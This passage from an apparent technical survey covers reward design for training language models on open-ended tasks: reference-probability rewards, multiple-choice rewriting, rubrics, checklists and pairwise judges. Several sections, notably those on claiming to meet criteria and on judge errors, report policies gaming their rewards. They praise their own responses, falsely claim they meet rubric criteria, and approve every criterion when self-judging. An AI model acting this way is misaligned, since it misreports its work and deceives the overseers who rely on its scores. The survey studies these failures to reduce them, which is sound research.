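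Huang and colleagues recommend using rules alone where their precision and recall are high, and a hybrid where recall is low, with a discriminative model for the second check. Gupta and Joshi describe two designs that give the model less influence. One uses a model that scores individual reasoning steps, but only when the rule has rejected every answer in the group. This avoided the reward hacking that occurred when the same kind of model supplied the reward for all answers.

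In the other design, Cai and colleagues use a small verifier to estimate how often the rule rejects correct answers. The verifier checks about 10% of the rejected answers, and they then adjust the weights of accepted and rejected answers to match the estimate. In a test where the rule's errors depended on the answer's format, this raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. An answer that fooled the verifier would distort the estimate but would not earn a reward for doing so.

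## Reference probabilities and multiple-choice rewriting

All the verifiers discussed so far compare the policy's answer with the reference, which is hard to do for free text. Some developers avoid this comparison by rewarding reasoning that makes the reference answer probable under the policy. Others turn the task into a multiple-choice question, which exact match can grade reliably.

### The probability of the reference answer

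Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, propose a method called VeriFree. The policy writes its reasoning $z$ for a prompt $x$ and stops before the final answer. A program then inserts the reference $y^*$ and computes the probability that the policy would have written it at that point:

$$R_{\mathrm{VeriFree}} = \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)$$

If the reasoning points to pneumonia and the policy would then answer "pneumonia" 80% of the time, the reward is 0.8. If it points to asthma, the reward might be 0.02.

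When only one string counts as correct, this reward has the same average as exact match. The average exact-match reward, over all reasoning and all answers, is

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)\,\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]\Big]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]$ is 1 for the reference and 0 for every other answer, so only one term of the sum remains:

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)\big]$$

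This is the average VeriFree reward. Exact match samples one answer and pays 1 or 0, while VeriFree pays the chance of success directly. If that chance is 0.3, the exact-match reward has a standard deviation of 0.46 and the VeriFree reward doesn't vary at all. (A separate verifier's soft score removes noise in a similar way.)

The gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)\big)\Big]$$

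The first part makes successful reasoning more likely, and the second teaches the policy to write the reference after it. Two earlier methods gave the second part the same weight regardless of the reasoning. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the reasoning ends with seven apples but the reference is 6. The earlier methods would still train the policy to write "6", which teaches it to contradict itself. VeriFree gives the second part almost no weight in this case.

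VeriFree also removes the incentive to list several answers. The policy in the earlier example finds the right disease 30% of the time with one guess and 70% with a list of five. Because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, reasoning that leaves five diseases equally likely gets a reward of at most 0.2 when the right one is among them, or 0.14 on average. Reasoning that settles on the best guess with a probability of 0.9 gets at least 0.27 on average.

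In the paper's own tests, VeriFree did about as well as a model-based verifier. Qwen3-1.7B scored 33.3% on MMLU-Pro before training, 46.9% after VeriFree and 47.0% after training with the verifier. VeriFree's gains varied a lot by subject: mathematics rose from 38.9% to 64.1% and history from 21.0% to 29.9%, but law only from 17.3% to 20.0%. Training with the verifier did no better in law (18.7%), so matching errors are probably not what limits this small model in law.

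### Averaging over the words

The probability of a reference answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks quickly with length. If a policy gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.7, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.00000002. According to *RLPR*, VeriFree uses only reference answers shorter than seven tokens.

RLPR takes the mean of the token probabilities instead:

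$$r = \frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y^*|}\pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, z, y^*_{<t})$$

The paper compares two three-token references with probabilities of (0.01, 0.7, 0.9) and (0.05, 0.7, 0.9). Their products are 0.0063 and 0.0315, a fivefold difference caused by one unlikely token, while their means are 0.54 and 0.55.

The mean is more stable, but it is no longer the chance of giving the correct answer, so the equality with exact match no longer holds. It can also stay high when the decisive words have low probability. Suppose the reference is "reduced supply with unchanged demand" and the reasoning leads to the opposite conclusion. The policy might give "reduced" and "unchanged" probabilities of 0.05 each and the other three words 0.9 each. The product is 0.002, but the mean is 0.56. Words whose probability doesn't depend on the reasoning cancel out when the algorithm compares answers within a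 group. In a long reference, though, small changes in the probabilities of many unimportant words can outweigh a change in the one that matters.

RLPR also subtracts $r'$, the score that the reference gets when the policy does no reasoning, and limits the result to between 0 and 1:

$$\hat r = \mathrm{clip}(r - r',\ 0,\ 1)$$

Subtracting $r'$ doesn't by itself change the group-relative advantages, since $r'$ is the same for every answer to a question. Clipping changes them because it sets the reward to 0 whenever the reasoning makes the reference less likely than it would be with no reasoning. RLPR then drops questions whose rewards vary too little, using a threshold that adjusts to the average spread of rewards during training.

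Gupta and Joshi report that on general questions this reward reaches a ROC-AUC of about 0.90 against human labels, compared with 0.61 for a rule and 0.69 for a model-based verifier. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counted as half. For a yes-or-no verifier it equals $(1+J)/2$, where $J$ is again the share of signal left after random errors, so the rule's 0.61 gives $J = 0.22$.

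The difference in results after training was much smaller. The RLPR paper trained Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 non-mathematical questions and averaged its scores on four tests of general reasoning. The model scored 44.9 before training, 54.7 after training with the rule, and 56.1 after training with RLPR. RLPR's lead over the rule was also 1.4 points for a small Gemma model, and 4.1 points for Llama-3.1-8B. A published model trained with a model-based verifier scored 54.8, and VeriFree scored 52.6. The model trained with the rule may have learned to write answers that the rule accepts. If so, the rule's errors on a fixed set of answers would overstate its disadvantage in training.

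### Sharing the credit between wordings

VeriFree and RLPR never score the answer that the policy actually gives. Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, do score it, by asking how likely the reference is after the kind of reasoning that leads to that answer. Their Conditional Expectation Reward (CER) is

$$\mathrm{CER}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z' \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y)}\big[\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z')\big]$$

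The expectation is over reasoning $z'$ that ends in answer $y$. The policy can't sample such reasoning directly, so Xiao and colleagues use the $M$ pieces of reasoning that it has already written for the question and weight each one by how likely it makes $y$:

$$\mathrm{CER}(y) \approx \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{M} \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z_j)\,\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z_j)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z_j)}$$

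One training question is whether quantum physics is deterministic, and the reference answer is "No". Suppose half of the policy's reasoning supports that answer and half opposes it, with the following invented probabilities.

| Answer | After supporting reasoning | After opposing reasoning | Exact match | CER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 0.50 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.48 |
| "Quantum physics is not deterministic" | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.48 |
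| "Yes" | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.03 |

For the paraphrase, the calculation is (0.30 × 0.50 + 0.01 × 0.02) / (0.30 + 0.01) = 0.48. The paraphrase gets as much reward as the reference because the same reasoning leads to both. In the actual training example, the policy wrote ten different wordings of "no" in 16 answers, and all of them got a positive reward.

CER moves reward from the reference to related answers without changing the average. Weighting each answer's CER by its probability gives

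$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\sum_{z'} \pi_\theta(z' \mid x, y)\,\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z') = \sum_{z'} \pi_\theta(z' \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z') = \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$$

The first step sums the joint probability of each piece of reasoning and its answer over all answers. The final result is the probability of the reference, which is also the average exact-match reward.

CER trains the policy differently from exact match, even though the two objectives are equal for every policy and therefore have the same gradient. The difference arises because Xiao and colleagues treat each reward as a fixed number during the update, so the update makes every well-rewarded answer more likely, including the paraphrase.

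They trained two models on 50,000 non-mathematical university questions. The table shows average scores on four mathematics tests and two general multiple-choice tests.

| Reward | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 30.8 | 38.9 |
| Exact match | 46.5 | 49.5 |
| Rule (Math-Verify) | 47.6 | 51.7 |
| VeriFree | 44.9 | 48.4 |
| Model-based verifier | 47.7 | 51.8 |
| CER | 48.7 | 52.3 |
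| Average of rule and CER | 49.0 | 52.5 |

CER beat exact match by 2.2 and 2.8 points, but it beat the rule by only 1.1 and 0.6. Adding the rule to CER made little difference. When the training questions were mathematical, CER alone scored slightly below the rule, and the combination beat both by 0.3 to 0.6 points. Xiao and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance. None of the tests requires free-text answers, where tolerance of paraphrases should help most.

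VeriFree's low scores are surprising because its reward should equal the exact-match reward on average. It scored 1.1 to 1.6 points lower on these questions but 3.8 to 5.0 points higher after mathematical training, so an equal average reward evidently doesn't guarantee equal results. Comparisons between papers are even less certain, because Gupta and Joshi found that the same method gets different scores under different evaluation graders.

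CER also takes longer to train. With $M = 16$, training the smaller model took 67.4 hours, compared with 45.2 for exact match and 57.5 for the model-based verifier. With $M = 1$, the weights in the formula cancel, leaving only the probability of the reference. Training then took 47.0 hours, and the average score was 46.4, no better than exact match.

### What these rewards do with difficult references

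Suppose the policy reasons correctly about the price of grain and concludes that less grain reached the market while people wanted just as much. VeriFree doesn't penalise this wording, because it doesn't score the policy's own answer. But the reference, "reduced supply with unchanged demand", is one of many ways to state the conclusion, so its probability might be 0.01 after good reasoning and 0.0001 after bad. Good reasoning still gets the higher reward, but the difference is tiny. VeriFree calculates the advantage for the reasoning by simply subtracting the mean of the other rewards, so this question would hardly affect training compared with one that has a one-word answer. Variation in correct wording therefore still weakens the training signal, though less abruptly than under exact match.

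RLPR's average would be larger, because the later words are easy to predict from the first ones. Both methods may still favour textbook language in the reasoning, because a chain of thought that mentions "reduced supply" makes the reference more likely than one that reaches the same conclusion in everyday words. Gupta and Joshi report that probability rewards still give correct paraphrases too little credit, and that adding equivalent answers as references improved VeriFree only slightly.

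Different correct answers are a bigger problem than different wordings of the same answer. Suppose a question asks for a drug that lowers blood pressure, and the reference is amlodipine. Reasoning that chooses lisinopril, which is also correct, might leave amlodipine with a probability of 0.02, while reasoning that describes the main types of drug without choosing one might leave it with 0.2. VeriFree would then give the undecided reasoning ten times the reward. CER gives lisinopril some credit, but only to the extent that the reasoning behind it could also have led to amlodipine. None of the formulas can detect a correct answer that the policy reaches by a different route from the reference.

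For the same reason, CER can reward a wrong answer. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, the policy answered 13 to a counting question whose answer is 14 and earned a reward of 0.313. They attribute this to the closeness of the two numbers, but the formula doesn't measure numerical distance. The reasoning that led to 13 must also have made 14 fairly likely. In medicine, a policy that often confuses two diseases would also get partial credit for naming the wrong one, even if the two need opposite treatments.

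If the reference is wrong, all three methods reward the reasoning that leads to the mistake. If none of the policy's reasoning makes the wrong reference likely, the rewards are all close to 0, so VeriFree changes little and RLPR may drop the question because its rewards vary too little. A wrong reference that reflects a common misconception is more harmful, because some of the policy's reasoning will lead to it and earn a high reward. A vague reference such as "it depends on several factors" may be about equally likely after any reasoning, so the policy learns very little from it.

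### Keeping other answers alive

In *DARL*, Huang and colleagues argue that RLPR makes the policy overfit to the reference, which matters most in writing. They compare the mean token probability of the reference, $r(y^*)$, with that of the policy's own answer, $r(y)$, after the same reasoning:

$$\bar r = \alpha\, r(y^*) + \beta\,\Delta r\,\mathbf{1}\!\left[\Delta r \le \frac{r(y^*)}{\gamma}\right], \qquad \Delta r = \max\big(r(y^*) - r(y),\ 0\big)$$

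The policy earns a bonus for an answer that is less probable than the reference, as long as the gap is small. The formula includes no check on the underlying assumption that if the reasoning makes both answers likely, both are probably right.

The default settings are $\beta = 0.01$, $\alpha = 0.99$ and $\gamma = 10$, so the bonus cannot exceed a thousandth of $r(y^*)$. The bonus can affect the ranking only when several pieces of reasoning make the reference almost equally likely. The reported gain over RLPR is still large, averaging 9.5 points on seven tests of logic, programming and writing.

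Most of that gain probably comes from something other than the diversity bonus. When Huang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0, which should leave plain RLPR, the policy averaged 59.2 on three of the tests. The published RLPR row averages 52.8 on the same three. DARL averages 62.6, so the diversity bonus accounts for about 3.5 of the roughly 10 points. On six reasoning tests, DARL's average lead over RLPR was 1.3 points, nearly all of it from one mathematics contest.

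DARL's policy assigned a higher probability than RLPR's to both the reference answers and reworded versions of them. If RLPR had overfitted to the wording of the references, one would expect its policy to assign the original answers a higher probability than DARL's.

The writing scores are more informative for choosing between a rule-based reward and a probability reward. None of the policies trained on writing tasks, and a model scored their texts.

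| Starting model | Untrained | Rule | RLPR | DARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.3 | 54.5 | 67.5 | 70.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.3 | 20.7 | 53.5 | 71.6 |

The rule-trained policy wrote worse than the RLPR one in both cases. The rule seems to have seriously damaged Llama's writing, although the untrained score may be a mistake, since five scores in that row of the published table also appear in an unrelated model's row. The rule-trained Llama also did badly at programming and logic puzzles, so its abilities may have broken down generally.

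*OPERA* (Jiang, Fan et al., 2026) uses reference probabilities to train directly on creative writing. It computes how likely the reference text is after the policy's reasoning and full response, and rewards each response by the share of its group that it outscores. A second reward counts how often the reference becomes more likely after the policy writes a word such as "wait" or "but". The group ranking had an average rank correlation of 0.58 with strong judge models.

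The ranking added little on its own, perhaps because an excellent story doesn't necessarily make a particular reference more likely. Qwen3-8B scored 76.6 on WritingBench after imitating 20,000 examples, 77.2 after further training with the ranking alone, and 78.2 with both rewards. On a second test of creative writing, the ranking alone lowered the score from 71.9 to 71.3.

### Turning writing into a choice

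*Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) keeps the exact rule but turns the task into a multiple-choice question. Each prompt in the preference data has a preferred response and a rejected one. A program puts the two in random order, labels them A and B, and asks the policy which is better. The policy reasons and then gives a boxed letter, and the reward is 1 if that letter belongs to the preferred response and 0 otherwise. The method allows more than two options, but the experiments used pairs.

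They built about 20,000 such questions and removed those that the model already answered correctly more than 85% of the time. In early experiments with these questions alone, the policy's responses became very short, which is hardly surprising when a full response is one letter. They therefore added a small amount of ordinary training, in which the policy writes responses and a reward model scores them:

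$$J = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[\text{chosen option} = \text{preferred response}]\big] + 0.1\;\mathbb{E}\big[R_{\mathrm{model}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The second term used only 5% of one of their ordinary prompt sets. For comparison, they trained the same models with the reward model on a full set of about 20,000 prompts. The table shows the average score on seven tests of chat, creative writing and instruction following.

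| Starting model | Untrained | Reward model only | Multiple choice and reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 32.7 | 37.5 | 40.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 29.0 | 29.0 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 35.4 | 37.9 | 38.4 |

These averages combine tests with different scales, and one chat test accounts for nearly half of the 14B reasoning model's 3.3-point lead. The 14B model's creative-writing score also rose, from 69.5 with the reward model to 75.7.

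Multiple-choice rewriting lets a policy earn rewards by guessing. With two options, a guess is right half the time, which is a false positive rate of 0.5 in the model of random errors and limits $J$ to 0.5. Guessing slows learning but gives the policy nothing to exploit, because lucky and unlucky guesses cancel out over many questions. Shortcuts are more dangerous. Random ordering keeps the policy from gaining by always choosing A, but it could still choose the longer response, which is often the one people prefer, as Chang and colleagues found. A correct letter is also weak evidence of sound reasoning, as Lin and colleagues showed with law questions.

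The tests require the policy to write, so the scores above are evidence that some of its skill at judging writing carries over, though good judgment doesn't guarantee good writing. Zhang and colleagues also trained the 14B reasoning model on the same preferences with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which directly makes preferred responses more likely than rejected ones. It scored only 33.8, so access to the preference data doesn't by itself explain the gain. The multiple-choice policy's responses were about as long as those of the policy trained with the reward model, so a length bias in the judges is also an unlikely explanation.

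The transfer seems to depend on reasoning. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which doesn't write out long reasoning before it answers, gained only 0.5 points over the reward model and did slightly worse on one of the two creative-writing tests. A reasoning model may learn to compare possible responses while it plans its own, and a model that answers immediately has less chance to.

The experiments don't include a run with only the small reward-model term, so some of the lead could come from using the reward model less, since heavy training on a reward model can lead to reward hacking. ExamQA would allow a cleaner test because its questions exist as both multiple-choice originals and free-text versions. A developer could train one policy on each form, then have people grade both policies' free-text answers.

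## Rubrics, checklists and pairwise comparison

Many open-ended questions have no reference answer that a good response could match, but an expert can usually list what a good response should contain. A *rubric* is such a list. Someone writes criteria for a prompt and gives each one a weight, a language model acting as judge decides which criteria the response meets, and a program combines the verdicts:

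$$R(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, g_k(x,y)}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

The verdict $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that response $y$ to prompt $x$ meets criterion $k$, and 0 otherwise. Criteria that describe mistakes have negative weights. The denominator is the sum of the positive weights, so a response scores 1 if it meets every criterion with a positive weight and none with a negative weight.

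### How a criterion differs from a keyword

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, give a small rubric for the request to introduce the idea of reinforcement learning. A response earns 3 points for a logical step-by-step structure and 6 for explaining the agent, the environment and the reward. It loses 7 points if it confuses the roles of environment and reward. Suppose a policy writes these answers:

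(a) "A program tries things out, sees how its surroundings respond, and repeats whatever earns it points."

(b) "First the agent acts. Then the reward responds to the action. The environment is the score that the agent learns to raise."

(c) "Agent, environment, reward."

The table compares the rubric with a keyword rule that looks for the three technical terms.

| Answer | Keyword coverage | Structure (+3) | Elements (+6) | Confusion (−7) | Rubric reward |
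|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) everyday words | 0 | no | yes | no | 0.67 |
| (b) roles swapped | 1 | yes | no | yes | −0.44 |
| (c) bare list | 1 | no | no | no | 0 |

The keyword rule gives full marks to the two bad answers and nothing to the good one. The rubric ranks the good one first because a criterion describes something the response has to explain, in whatever words. But the rubric's scores depend on the judge. If the judge credited answer (b) with explaining the elements because all three terms appear, that answer's reward would rise from −0.44 to 0.22.

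### Rubrics as Rewards

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts. Writing that many rubrics by hand would be expensive, so OpenAI models wrote them from reference answers, averaging 7.5 criteria per prompt. In one example, a patient has too much acid in his blood, and the criteria include using the right formula, recommending a safe first dose and explaining why doctors only partly correct the problem at first.

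The rubric can also require content that the reference answer doesn't contain. For one chemistry question, the reference answer is a single sentence about which liquid dissolves more boric acid, but the rubric has seven criteria. One criterion is that the response explains "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers" copied from the question.

Gunjal and colleagues report relative gains over a judge that rates each response from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The gains were up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. The best results came from showing the judge the rubric and asking for one overall rating, rather than from the weighted sum.

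A smaller experiment shows where the gains come from. The table lists each policy's score on 1,000 HealthBench prompts after training on 3,500 others.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4 |
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9 |
| Rating with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rating with a rubric written without a reference | 32.0 |
| Rating with a rubric written from a reference | 35.9 |
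| Rating with a rubric written by people | 34.8 |

Giving the judge a reference answer accounted for 7.8 of the 12 points between the plain rating and the best rubric. Rubrics added the other 4.2, a useful gain. But HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, so a policy trained on rubrics has an advantage there, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the main evaluation. These objections apply less to the smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test.

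In another test, some parts of the rubric made little difference. Removing the labels that mark criteria as essential or optional raised the score from 37.2 to 38.8, and removing the criteria for common mistakes left it at 37.2. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that it is hard for a model to predict which mistakes a policy will make.

Researchers at Scale AI, Meta, Cohere, Alibaba and other companies have published work on rubrics or related rewards, but this doesn't show that the companies trained their products with them. Zhou and colleagues cite the developers of the Kimi models among those who use rubric scores in reinforcement learning. Rubrics can also be used alongside rules. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study in which checkable rewards for closed questions and rubrics for open ones worked better together than either did alone.

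### When partial credit is worth its errors

A checklist reward is the share of a prompt's requirements that the response meets. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt with three requirements: the response must consist of exactly three bullet points, mention Paris and avoid the word "travel". A response that meets two of them scores 2/3, while a yes-or-no reward would score it 0.

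Partial credit has a cost if only complete success counts, because it rewards failures. But averaging many verdicts also evens out the judge's random errors. Dash and colleagues ask when a checklist brings the policy's update closer to the one that a perfect yes-or-no reward would produce. For a fully correct response, it is enough that the judge recognises a met criterion at least as reliably as a single overall judge recognises a correct response. For a failing response, they prove that the checklist is at least as good as the single judge if the judge's errors on different criteria are independent and

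$$\big(1-q' + (p'+q'-1)\,\Delta\big)^2 + \frac{1}{4K} \;\le\; 1-q$$

Here $K$ is the number of criteria and $\Delta$ is the share of them that the failing response meets. The checklist judge accepts a share $p'$ of met criteria and rejects a share $q'$ of unmet ones. The single judge rejects a share $q$ of failing responses. The first term is the square of the average credit the failing response gets, and the second is an upper limit on the remaining noise.

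Suppose a checklist has ten criteria and $p'$ and $q'$ are both 0.9. If a failing response meets three criteria, the left side is 0.14, so the checklist is sure to help if the single judge wrongly accepts at least 14% of such responses. The threshold rises to 36% at six criteria and 70% at nine, so partial credit is riskiest for near misses. Adding criteria reduces the noise but not the credit that failing responses receive, so a long checklist can't make up for a lenient judge.

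The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It counts any credit for an incomplete response as an error, although in practice that credit can be useful when every response in a group fails.

In experiments by Dash and colleagues, checklist rewards from a language model raised scores on IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, by up to 11.1 points. The researchers also let the policy judge its own responses. Without safeguards, its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400, as it learned to answer yes to almost every criterion. Training the judge on labelled examples and penalising it for approving too much reduced the problem.

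### Comparing two pieces of writing

Criteria are harder to write for stories, because a story can meet them all and still be dull. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a judge that reads two responses to the same prompt. The judge writes principles that suit the prompt, criticises both responses and scores each from 0 to 10.

Jia and colleagues built this judge from Qwen3-32B-Base. They first trained it to imitate 1,000 critiques by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude had favoured the response shown first about 60% of the time, so they kept a pair only if Claude's choice matched the recorded preference in both orders. They then trained the judge by reinforcement learning, with a rule-based reward for giving the preferred response the higher score. A rule works here because the judge's answer can be checked against the recorded preference, whereas the writing itself has no checkable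 answer.

To train the writing model, the algorithm picks one response from each group at random as the reference. Every response that beats it gets an advantage of +1, and the rest get −1. If the third-best of eight stories is the reference, only the top two get +1. Over many draws, better stories win more often. The references also improve as the writing model does, so the reward doesn't saturate as it can on a fixed scale.

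Jia and colleagues report that the writing model improved steadily and resisted reward hacking better than one trained on a conventional reward model, which scores each response separately. However, their training curves measure quality with another reward model, which is weaker evidence than judgments from human readers. Comparing stories within a group also gives no signal against a bad habit they all share, because the habit doesn't affect which story wins.

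### Claiming to meet the criteria

One such habit is praising the response within the response. Jia and colleagues describe writing models that add long explanations of how well the text meets the user's request, even when it doesn't. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists self-praise, flattery and wordiness as typical ways models exploit rubric judges.

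*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares two policies that were prepared differently, then trained on science questions with the same kind of rubric reward. One had first imitated complete responses by a larger model that could see the rubric. The other had first written its own responses while the larger model, also shown the rubric, supplied probabilities for each next word.

After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2% of the first policy's responses and 1.7% of the second's. Wang and colleagues then had the same judge regrade the flagged responses, instructing it to give no credit for mere claims of correctness or compliance. The first policy's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the second's barely changed, from 0.894 to 0.889. Because the judge regraded only flagged responses, the first policy's flagged responses lost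 an average of about 0.57 each.

In one example, the task was to derive a formula from statistical physics. The first policy described a derivation without giving it, and claimed that its answer was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria. The judge gave it a perfect score. The second policy wrote out equations and got 0.648.

This is close to keyword matching, since the policy got credit for fulfilling a requirement by naming it. The difference in preparation probably explains why only one policy learned to do this. Responses written to satisfy a rubric may contain phrases about satisfying it, and a policy that imitates them starts out using phrases the judge will reward. The collapse may also be specific to this run or to this late stage of training. In the study's main comparison, policies prepared by imitation still scored 0.682 and 0.815 on the same kind of questions, with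 a different judge that had to quote evidence.

### Judge errors and missing criteria

A stricter instruction helps when the judge misapplies the rubric, but the rubric may also leave out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues separate these two problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) regraded the responses with the same rubrics.

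To find judge errors, they looked at criteria that the training judge had begun to credit since the previous check, 25 steps earlier. The table shows the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel members rejected.

| Questions | Training judge | Agreement with panel before training | New credits rejected by the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
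| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Part of the rise could come from the measure itself, because random errors make up a larger share of new credits as real improvements become rarer, even if the policy isn't exploiting anything. But other results show that quality also fell. With the weak judge, the medical policy's HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277. With the stronger judge, it reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

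The judges often made mistakes because they didn't read a criterion closely. In a third of the 53,447 cases where a judge wrongly gave credit, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. In another 21%, the response was on the right topic but didn't make the required claim, so giving it credit was again much like matching keywords. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was similar.

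For the second problem, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with the strong judge against its starting model. With the rubric, the panel's judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, judges from the same three models preferred the starting model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, they rated the trained policy's responses 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 2.91 lower for conciseness and 1.02 lower overall. During training, the responses had grown from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

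The weighting of the rubrics is a likely reason. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact or a safety warning, made up 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that check for errors or unwanted content made up only 8.6%.

A more accurate judge can't make up for what a rubric omits. Suppose a rubric lists ten facts worth one point each. A short response states five of them correctly, while a long one states eight and adds three false claims that no criterion covers. A perfect judge scores them 5 and 8, so training favours the long response. If quality is the sum of a part $C$ that the rubric covers and a part $U$ that it omits, the reward is $C + e$, where $e$ is the judge's error. A better judge reduces $e$ but doesn't add $U$ to the reward.

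The stronger judge reduced the damage, however. By GPT-5.4's ratings, overall quality fell by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine, and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science. These ratings may somewhat exaggerate the remaining decline, because the instructions for judging without a rubric told the judges to mark down long lists with several errors. On HealthBench prompts, the overall rating fell by only 0.24. Each setting had one training run, and no humans compared the responses.

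The penalties in *Rubrics as Rewards* made no difference, so adding penalties for false claims and padding would probably help only if they targeted mistakes that the policy actually makes.

### How long the improvement lasts

Even a complete rubric becomes less informative as the policy learns to meet its criteria. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Focal Reward* that policies soon satisfy easy criteria, such as fluency, while harder ones remain unmet. With fixed weights, a polished response can score higher than one that meets the decisive requirement. Their method multiplies each weight by roughly $(1-P)^2$, where $P$ measures how fully the group's best responses already meet the criterion. Before rescaling, a criterion with $P = 0.9$ keeps 1% of its weight, and one with $P = 0.3$ keeps 49%. On three models, this raised average scores by 1.4 to 2.5 points over the best fixed weights.

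Other methods change the criteria during training. In *RARE* (2026), which trains models to write video scripts, all eight responses came to get full credit on more and more of the original criteria. When training continued from the same checkpoint with either the old rubric or a revised one, the revised rubric led to better scripts after 20 steps in all three tests. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) describes a system that switches to improving the rubrics whenever rewards no longer separate the responses in too many groups. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random selection of criteria at each step, which makes it harder for the policy to rely on a template.

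*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest-running improvement, from training Qwen3-4B to write short fiction. With a fixed rubric, the training reward kept rising, but the policy's win rate against the starting model levelled off at about 55–65% within a few hundred steps. The paper's method uses a frozen copy of the starting model to compare each story with the others in its group, one criterion at a time. It adds a new criterion every 100 steps and gives it half the total weight. With this method, the win rate reached about 75% by step 1,300, averaged over five runs, and human readers preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time.

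Rubric training can also fail early. In *Autorubric* (2026), a policy trained on 321 prompts peaked at 0.795 on held-out prompts at step 25 and fell to 0.629 by step 45. Its training score also fell, so the policy was not simply getting better at earning high scores from the judge. Repeated training on so few prompts may have caused the decline.

Training seems to stay useful for longer with rubrics than with rule-based rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that on many benchmarks, results improved early in training with verifiable rewards and then levelled off or got worse, while the gains from rubric-type rewards held or grew for longer. The gains did not all appear in one final model, so a developer who stops at a single checkpoint would get only some of them.
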